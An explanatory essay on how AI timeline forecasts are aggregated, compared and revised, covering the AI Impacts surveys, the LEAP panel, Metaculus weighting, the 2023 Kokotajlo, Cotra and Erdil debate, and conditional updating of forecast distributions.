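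This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. The move is still informative because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions both times. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years found by combining both kinds of question in 2022. The surveys are therefore better for detecting changes in researchers' opinions than for determining which year researchers expect. Distant dates also seem to move easily, whereas the expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, came forward by only one year on average.

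Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. This third approach avoids asking for a date. If a researcher joined ten years ago and thinks the field has since covered a third of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covered one field and assumed no acceleration, while HLMI requires even the slowest field to reach human level.

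### From three points to a curve

Three points say nothing about the years between them, and the two halves of the survey answered about different points. To combine everyone, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is the same family of curves as the waiting time for three discoveries, but here it is just a convenient shape. Its density is

*f(t)* = *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) × *θ^k*)

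where *k* sets the shape, *θ* stretches the curve in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

Suppose one person gave the median answers to the fixed-probability questions about HLMI, which were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 fits these answers well, reaching the same probabilities at 5, 20 and 53 years. Suppose someone else gave the median answers to the fixed-years questions, which were 10%, 30% and 50%. Doubling *θ* gives 10%, 24% and 50%. The middle value is six percentage points too low because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points.

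Some real fits were much worse. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which shrinks the remaining doubt from one in ten to about one in 5,000. The fitting program minimized the squared difference between probabilities, so an error of five points near 99% counted no more than the same error near 50%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

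Adamczewski tried other error measures and other families of curves, including some he designed to pass exactly through each respondent's three points, and the combined curve barely changed each time. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging probabilities

Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves. For each year, they calculated the ordinary mean of all respondents' probabilities that HLMI would have arrived by then. The table shows this calculation for the two imaginary respondents.

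| Years after the survey | First respondent | Second respondent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 30 | 69% | 38% | 53% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% | 65% |

The mean curve crosses 50% after about 28 years. This differs from the midpoint of the two medians, 30 years, because the calculation averages probabilities rather than dates. With all the real respondents, the same method gave 24 years, or 2047.

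Averaging the dates instead would give a useless result, because there is no limit to how late a date can be and a few people gave extremely late ones. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For a 90% chance of FAOL, the mean was about a million years.

The mean of probabilities is the forecast of someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's curve. It therefore includes both the respondents' disagreement and each person's own uncertainty, which usually makes it wide.

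### Medians and odds

The median is the most obvious alternative. For each year, the analyst lines up all the probabilities and takes the middle one. Suppose five people give these chances that a milestone will have arrived:

| Year | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0%, 2%, 10%, 30%, 90% | 26% | 10% |
| 2070 | 5%, 60%, 85%, 97%, 100% | 69% | 85% |

In 2040 the one enthusiast pulls the mean above the median, and in 2070 the one doubter pulls it below. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

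Taking the median date for each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability for each year, because if half the respondents reach 50% by a certain year, the middle probability for that year is 50%. But the median ignores how far the answers on either side are from the middle. Changing the 90% in the first row to 31% would leave the median at 10%.

Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* forecasters, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the difference with a forecaster who says 10% and a colleague who says either 1% or 0.1%.

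| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the odds are 1/9 and 1/99. Their product is 1/891, whose square root is about 0.0335, and odds of 0.0335 correspond to a probability of 3.2%.

The first colleague gives the event a 1% chance, and the second gives it 0.1%. The second colleague's lower forecast reduces the mean by less than half a percentage point, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds by about two-thirds. The mean discards information if the second colleague has good grounds for saying 0.1%. But if people say 0.1% when they merely feel that something is unlikely, the geometric mean of odds gives their overconfidence too much influence.

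The method doesn't work for this survey because it multiplies everyone's odds together, so a single answer of 0% makes the pooled chance 0%. At least half of the people who gave a chance of FAOL within ten years answered 0%.

An analyst can keep a single answer of 0% or 100% from determining the geometric mean of odds by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%. The result then depends heavily on the replacement value. If one person says 10% and another says 0%, counting the zero as 1% gives 3.2%, and counting it as 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean when he raised all answers below 10% to 10% and lowered all answers above 90% to 90%. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a little like treating anyone who claims to be more than 90% sure as only 90% sure, though the survey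 itself asked people for the year by which they saw a 90% chance.

### Merging tasks and occupations

The largest gap in the survey is the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The definitions are so similar that Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so a late date for "all occupations" is not very surprising. The FAOL question also lacked HLMI's assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

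Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one and merges the answers with equal weight. He also takes medians. The table compares his curve with the original analysis of each question.

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

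(His rerun puts the 50% point for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from the merger, because taking medians hardly changes the 50% year for either question. Taking medians matters more at the ends of the curves. The FAOL curve reaches 80% only in 2843 because a minority of respondents gave it little chance for centuries, and a median does not depend on how far their answers are from everyone else's. The merged curve looks more certain than the HLMI curve because it rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years rather than 79, even though it combines two sets of answers that contradict each other.

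Adamczewski argues for merging mostly because of how people use the results. Of the first 20 works he found citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date. Readers who see "2047" are therefore getting the earlier of two answers, usually without knowing about the later one.

That is a good reason to report both, but a weaker one for replacing them with 2073. If the answers depend this much on wording, researchers may not have a settled opinion for an average to measure. Adamczewski raises this possibility, and replies that Grace and colleagues already average across fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so anyone who objects to merging should also object to 2047. He has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is. The 2073 date is best read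 as showing that 2047 reflects one of several ways to combine the forecasts.

### Disagreement that the graph leaves out

The published graphs show a narrow 95% confidence band around the combined curve. Grace and colleagues computed it by bootstrapping, the resampling method that METR uses for its time horizons. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. With enough respondents, it would shrink almost to nothing, however much they disagreed. For example, if the 1,714 forecasts of HLMI for a given year had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the 95% band around their mean would extend less than two points either way.

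Individual experts disagree widely. On Adamczewski's merged curve, the chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. By 2103, the chance on the curve is 80%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

In the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one, so a combined figure of about 50% describes a forecast that few people made. The HLMI forecasts were also spread out, but they did not form two clusters.

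Adamczewski recommends shading the middle half of the individual curves instead of drawing the confidence band. This is his most useful proposal because it needs no assumption about which average is correct and lets readers see that the experts disagree.

### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% took the survey. With so few responses, the average for the whole group depends mostly on the people who didn't answer. Suppose respondents give HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by some year, and nonrespondents would have given 40%. The average for the whole group is then 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. Analyzing the collected answers more carefully can't correct for that difference.

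One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, suspected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decline because they disliked the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

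The project also looked into who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the group. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others, so their underrepresentation would have made the survey's date slightly too late. A small informal poll suggested that objections related to people's opinions might explain about 10% of refusals.

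These checks make a very large bias unlikely, especially on the questions about risk, where people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. The checks are less conclusive about dates, because AI Impacts could compare the backgrounds of people who did and didn't respond, but not their timelines.

The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many topics, so a respondent may have spent less than a minute estimating the year when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

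### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One question was about solving a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median date was about 2054. In September 2026, the month the survey results came out, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

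The answers were 21 months old by then, and the time horizons of leading models had grown from under an hour to more than 16 hours since they were collected. A survey published today may therefore describe what researchers thought about much weaker AI. The 2023 answers, which people still cite as the expert view, predate the first reasoning models.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

LEAP reduces this delay by questioning the same experts and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also asks members of the public the same questions for comparison. Panelists explain their answers in writing.

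Questioning the same people again makes changes easier to interpret. If a new survey gives an earlier date than the last one, researchers may have changed their minds or different researchers may have answered. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they gave in the summer of 2025. It had asked them to predict AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts were modest, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

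The same wave produced LEAP's conditional dates for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a 40% unconditional chance by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50%, which marks the median date, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), in the late 2050s.

Strictly, an analyst should multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median. Taking the medians first can give quite a different result, as an example with three imaginary panelists shows.

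| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' actual forecasts is 20%. The real figure for LEAP is probably closer to 40% than in this invented example, since such extreme combinations are unlikely to be typical of the panel, but it can't be calculated from the medians alone.

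Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2047 if it does. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2047. This forecast is easy to confuse with the 2023 survey's, which gave HLMI a 50% chance by the same year. The superforecasters were asked about non-physical work, whereas HLMI also includes every physical task.

### Forecasting a vote

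For LEAP's AGI question, panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute can settle this with a vote, whereas nobody could test an AI in every non-physical occupation. But each panelist then has to forecast the other panelists' opinions as well as the technology.

A system could meet the definition in, say, 2040, but most of the panel might recognize this only in 2043, after people had seen it work in enough occupations. A majority could also agree too early, after an impressive release. The question used the 90th-percentile professional as its standard, while a footnote in the institute's announcement gives a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

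The same method caused confusion over an earlier LEAP question about 2030. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the closest match. It presented the average answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected its wording after critics objected.

Two panelists could both answer 25% for rapid progress and mean different things. One might feel sure that a quarter of the panel would choose rapid progress and three-quarters would choose something slower, and so think rapid progress had no chance of winning the vote. The other might see a one-in-four chance that everyone would choose rapid progress and a three-in-four chance that nobody would. Only the second panelist's 25% is a probability that rapid progress will happen.

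### A pool that never closes

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has no survey dates at all. Users enter a probability curve for a question and can change it whenever they like, and the site continuously publishes a combined forecast. For questions about dates, it averages the curves much as Grace and colleagues did, but gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from the oldest to the newest, and weights forecast number *n* in proportion to

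*e*^√*n*

With 100 forecasters, the 20 most recent forecasts have nearly 70% of the total weight. Older forecasts therefore lose influence even if nobody withdraws them, and the combined forecast can shift within days of a new AI model's release.

The combined forecast date on Metaculus can move even when nobody has changed their mind. If 20 people with short timelines join the question after a dramatic announcement, they dominate the average for a while. Users choose which questions to answer and can usually see the current combined forecast before making their own, so their opinions are less independent than survey respondents' opinions. However, Metaculus scores its users, which gives them a reason to think harder than someone hurrying through a questionnaire.

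The site's main question about general AI had a median in the early 2030s at the end of 2025. Its criteria go beyond office work and include a robot that can assemble a model car. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also had central estimates in the 2030s. These dates differ from the survey's 2047 partly because the definitions and participants differ. The survey's answers were also more than two years old, and the last time AI Impacts compared such answers, researchers' HLMI date had moved by 13 years in little more than one year.

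## Why informed forecasters still disagree by decades

Different definitions and averaging methods explain only part of the gap between published dates. In 2023 three specialists forecast the same milestone on the same day, and their medians were up to 36 years apart.

The kind of argument forecasters rely on may explain some of their disagreement. Some who see a technical path to advanced AI give early, narrow distributions, while some with qualitative arguments give late, wide ones. Amodei sees such a path, and in early 2025 he left almost no probability after 2030. Karpathy listed abilities that AI lacked and expected advanced AI to take about ten years.

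Many other forecasters don't fit a simple link between method and timeline. Erdil builds mathematical models of AI progress, and his forecast dates are among the latest of any well-known forecaster. Yudkowsky argues qualitatively and expects superhuman AI to be deadly, but won't give a date. Mowshowitz relies on judgment and still gives Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) nearly even odds of arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo saw a technical path in early 2026 and had an early median, but his distribution was very wide. How far a forecaster trusts the path matters more, as the 2023 debate shows.

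### Three forecasts of one event

In the debate *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The three worked at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Epoch AI respectively at the time. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

The three forecasters' full probability distributions overlapped much more than those dates suggest. Ord observes in the Forethought essay that all three had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Erdil's was the widest, with a one-in-three chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of one longer than 175. Cotra gave a 25% chance that events would move at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's typical scenario and a 15% chance that they would move at least as slowly as in Erdil's.

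Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected companies to build advanced AI from language models, with a lot of tinkering, but Kokotajlo thought it would take much less computation. That difference mattered because training budgets were still small enough to multiply quickly. Once they reached tens of billions of dollars, further growth would have to wait for new chip factories.

Suppose computation grows tenfold a year for three years and then doubles each year. An AI that needs 1,000 times today's computation arrives in three years, while one that needs 100,000 times as much takes nearly ten. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before the fast growth ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

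Cotra's and Kokotajlo's medians were nine years apart, yet Cotra remarked that it was hard to argue about 25% versus 50% because so little evidence separates the two. A single observation three times as likely if Kokotajlo was right as if he was wrong would have moved her from 25% to 50%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also allowed for delays differently. Kokotajlo thought people underestimate how long plans take, but he didn't see this as a reason to flatten a measured trend. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. Erdil preferred to stretch the whole forecast, which adds decades when the starting estimate is long.

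Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar skills the way people do, whose brains evolved for hunting but can also run companies. This was a major reason Erdil expected AI to leave gaps that people would have to fill. Cotra thought companies could get around the problem by training AI directly on AI research, so that it had instincts for coding.

The forecasters disagreed most about the models themselves. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, 30 years later, a model like Davidson's would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. He roughly agreed with Cotra if it did, but if it didn't, he saw no other clear route to advanced AI and expected a much longer wait.

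Erdil could give Cotra's model a 50% chance of being right and still have a median 27 years later than hers. Suppose her model gave an 80% chance of advanced AI within 40 years, and the chance was only 20% if the model fails. Weighting the two equally gives a 50% chance within 40 years. That matches Erdil's median of 40 years, about three times Cotra's.

### What would have changed their minds

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario and asked each of them how likely AGI by 2027 would seem to them after each stage. The table shows their answers.

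| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI coworkers that roughly double researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
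| Early 2026: AI does practically all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Someone who trusted all three equally would have started at 25%. Erdil's answer barely rises until AI takes over the research, and then it jumps from 30% to 95%. He explained that he had pictured an AI doing nearly all the work of running the company, which would already be AGI. If the AI automated the research but couldn't do the company's other jobs, he might change his answer only slightly, or not at all.

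In a later comment, reproduced in *ai timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late. He had expected to be 90% sure of AGI by 2027 once that happened, but in August 2026 he gave SAR only an even chance before 2029. One participant had warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been reached.

All three have changed their forecasts since 2023. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, to December 2030, before his November 2026 forecast returned it almost to where it started.

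Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially by early 2025. She had funded tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to take two to three years to master them. AI was on course to do so in half that time. However, she had also expected a useful agent that could book flights and do simple shopping, and none had appeared. She wrote that if such an agent had also appeared, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. In November 2026, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

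Erdil had guessed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. His median for remote work was apparently about 2055 by early 2025 and about 2045 later that year. He did not change it more because AI's ability to stay coherent through long tasks was improving only about as fast as he had expected. His latest median, for full automation, is 2040. His expected wait has fallen from 40 years to about 14, and the gap between him and Kokotajlo has fallen from 36 years to a little over a decade, although the milestones are not identical.

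### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

Three people are too few to show how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured it among LEAP's 339 experts. Their method relies on a standard identity for pooled forecasts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

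Suppose one person's forecast centers on 2035 and another's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast is 25. The two centers each lie five years from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the uncertainty within each forecast and half from the disagreement between the two.

LEAP's result was almost the same. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between them accounted for 51%. If all the experts agreed on a central forecast but were no surer of it, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would shrink by only about 30%. The questions were about quantities such as AI's share of working hours and electricity use, so the split might differ for AGI dates.

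Profession explains very little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists as a group were less skeptical than people often assume.

The project analyzed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations, including some from superforecasters and the public. People who expected fast progress tended to extend recent trends, such as METR's time horizons, and often mentioned AI improving itself. Those who expected slow progress pointed to energy, computing costs and training data, or thought that AI would need a fundamentally new design.

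Experts often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the recent progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow within those five years.

The question about Millennium Prize problems shows several of these differences. Experts with high forecasts cited a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk, and noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. The question required AI to solve a problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, and experts with high forecasts counted more kinds of help as substantial.

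The optimists were right about that question, since AI solved one of the problems in 2026. But that case favored them, because a computer can check a proof. Their reasoning may be less reliable where answers are harder to check.

### Capability and its effects

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated the two questions. Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the American economy, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

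Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61.4% on average. The experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Differences between the groups were again small compared with differences within each group.

Economists who assumed the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate, an economy takes about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. The 2023 debaters also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy, and Kokotajlo expected this about four years after AI could replace remote workers. Energy use would have to double every five months, whereas the fastest doubling on record took about 18 years. Energy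 use and economic output are different measures, but that difference doesn't explain such a large gap between the forecasts.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about "self-sufficient" AI, which could keep expanding its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Much of their discussion is about humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down.

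Forecasters who agree on when AI will gain a capability can still disagree on the timing of milestones that include an effect on the world. An economist could accept Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder milestone and still expect a much longer wait for AI that doubles the pace of technological progress, which is one of Ord's examples of transformative AI.

### How people reacted to one report

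On November 5, 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave forecasters with very different views the same new evidence, and many of them changed their forecasts, including the AI Futures forecasters. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led such work at OpenAI, warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz. In 2023, Cotra had described his timelines as perhaps a bit longer than hers because he expected everything to be "hard and annoying".

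Mowshowitz moved in the same direction but thought some people were overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if development continued unhindered and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He was right to ask why people had needed METR's report, because people should change their forecasts only as far as the evidence surprises them. Someone who already believed Anthropic's public statements had less reason to change their forecast than someone who had dismissed them as marketing.

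The test was confounded because AI was also producing major mathematical results that autumn, and some forecasters had probably changed their minds before they published a new date.

Other forecasters hardly changed their forecasts. Three weeks after the report, Erdil's median was only five years earlier than in 2025. Tadepalli argued that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from automated AI research to everything else, which METR didn't study.

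Two people can fully accept the same evidence and still revise their forecasts by very different proportions, depending on how long they think the remaining work will take. Suppose both expected SAR in four years, and METR's report persuades them that it will take one. The first thinks AI will master all other cognitive work a year after that, so the total wait falls from five years to two, a drop of 60%. The second thinks the remaining work will take 20 years, because AI has to learn from hospitals, courts and offices that keep poor records, so the total falls from 24 years to 21, a drop of 12.5%.

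The second person might still need to shorten their forecast further if superhuman researchers would speed up the remaining work. A fourfold speedup would cut 20 years to five. To examine this possibility, Davidson split the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought and the other two were slightly stronger.

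Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger than before. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labor would then have to believe that research effort yields more progress than it used to. But the extra chips in Tadepalli's explanation could speed up progress without making any link stronger.

Even a strong loop would not answer all of this skeptic's doubts. Davidson measures "better AI" by the Epoch index, and a company could raise its score very quickly without learning how to run a hospital. Evidence from AI in ordinary workplaces would do more to persuade the skeptic than another report on AI research.

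### Whether disagreement should make everyone less certain

Ord thinks the lasting disagreement is itself evidence that everyone's distribution should be wide. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that the many intelligent, well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. But Ord argues that between people of equal ability, the other person sees more clearly half the time. Forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038.

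Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones have both responded to the evidence and still disagree, so stubbornness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, which is now what many people with long timelines expect.

One reply is that people should split the difference only with their equals, and not when they have seen better evidence or found a mistake in the opposing argument. Cotra has followed this principle. In 2023 she listed the people whose 2020 views had proved more accurate than hers, including Kokotajlo. By 2025 she deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research because they understood the arguments and had much more practice with the latest AI.

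A forecaster who trusts one probability curve more than another can still end up with a fairly wide forecast. Suppose someone gives three-quarters of the weight to a curve with a 60% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2040. The other quarter goes to a curve with a 5% chance by 2028 and a 60% chance after 2040. Compared with the favored curve, the combined forecast lowers the chance of arrival by 2028 from 60% to about 46%, but more than doubles the chance of arrival after 2040, from 10% to 22.5%.

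Ord is largely right about width, but a wide forecast need not have a late median. In Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biological anchors, a character repeatedly urges him to be humbler, as though humility always meant a later date. Erdil argued in the 2023 debate that forecasters can't simply be "more uncertain" about the year, because they first have to choose a typical timescale to be uncertain around. He chose decades, but someone else could choose years.

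Following Ord's advice also means changing one's forecast when experts change theirs. Ord published the 2038 median in March 2026, before Christiano, Patel and Sentinel changed their forecasts. A reader who adopted that median because it reflected expert opinion should now have an earlier one.

### Who becomes an expert, and what they can see

Counting expert opinions is useful only if those experts fairly represent the people who understand AI. Each of the three debaters had spent at least hundreds of hours on timelines. People who think advanced AI is close have more reason to do that than people who think it is a century away, who usually study something else.

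A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers expect advanced AI within ten years. If 20% of them take up forecasting, but only 1% of the other 9,000 do, there will be 200 forecasters with short timelines and 90 with longer ones. More than two-thirds of the forecasters would then expect advanced AI within ten years, compared with a tenth of all the researchers.

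LEAP reduces this problem by recruiting prominent scientists, economists and policy experts instead of people known for their timelines. Its panel expects much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. This difference doesn't show which group is right, since people who spend hundreds of hours on the question may have shortened their timelines because of what they learned.

Forecasters with short timelines also influence one another. Cotra admitted in 2025 that she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" on whether AI's poor performance as a personal assistant mattered. She had help from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland on her November post, which was about a report by METR, where she works. When such forecasters agree, there are fewer independent opinions than forecasters.

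Unequal access to unpublished models also divides forecasters. In 2023 Kokotajlo had inside access to OpenAI's work, but he told the other debaters he was hesitant to describe in detail how researchers might overcome the limits of current algorithms, so they couldn't check part of his case. But a job at an AI company doesn't guarantee better knowledge. A commenter on the debate pointed out that most employees don't spend their time testing what AI agents can do, and that only a minority work on agents that use unreleased models.

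Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted version of METR's report, even though her colleagues wrote it. But full access wouldn't have settled the question. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

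## How timeline forecasts are revised and scored

If a forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving this year and it doesn't arrive, they have to move that 10% to later dates or to "never", even without other news. The forecaster's median date can therefore move later every year without their having made a mistake.

### Revision when nothing has happened

Suppose a forecaster learns only that the event has not happened by time *s*. That rules out every earlier date. The remaining outcomes keep their relative probabilities but have to add up to 1 again, so for any later time *t*

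*F*(*t*, given no arrival by *s*) = (*F(t)* − *F(s)*) / (1 − *F(s)*)

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave advanced AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. If it has not arrived by January 2029, the same forecast implies a (0.63 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 49%, chance that it arrives by January 2033. The median moves from 2030 to 2033, and the chance that advanced AI has not arrived by January 2037 rises from 24% to 33%.

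How far the forecast moves depends on the shape of the curve. With an exponential wait, the median always stays the same number of years away. The table compares an exponential wait with a lognormal one, both with an initial median of five years. The logarithm of the lognormal wait has a standard deviation (σ) of 1.

| Uneventful years | Exponential: median date | Lognormal: median date | Lognormal: median wait left | Lognormal: chance in the next year |
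|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 5 | Year 5 | 5 years | 5% |
| 3 | Year 8 | Year 7.4 | 4.4 years | 15% |
| 5 | Year 10 | Year 9.8 | 4.8 years | 14% |
| 10 | Year 15 | Year 16 | 6 years | 12% |

The lognormal curve puts a 30% probability on the event happening by year 3. If it hasn't happened by then, the new median is year 7.4, when the old curve reaches 65% (the first 30% plus half of the remaining 70%).

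Forecasters who say every year that AI is five years away can be right each time, although people often mock them. If the arrival time follows an exponential distribution, the expected wait stays the same for as long as AI has not arrived. Forecasters should instead be judged on the probability they gave to AI arriving in the years that have already passed. If AI has not arrived after three years, that counts much more against a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance of arriving by then than against one who gave it 30%.

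A median forecast that stays the same for decades may need more explanation than one that moves later. Since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, according to the AI Futures Project. Twenty-five years without human-level AI should have moved his median later, unless other evidence moved it earlier by about the same amount.

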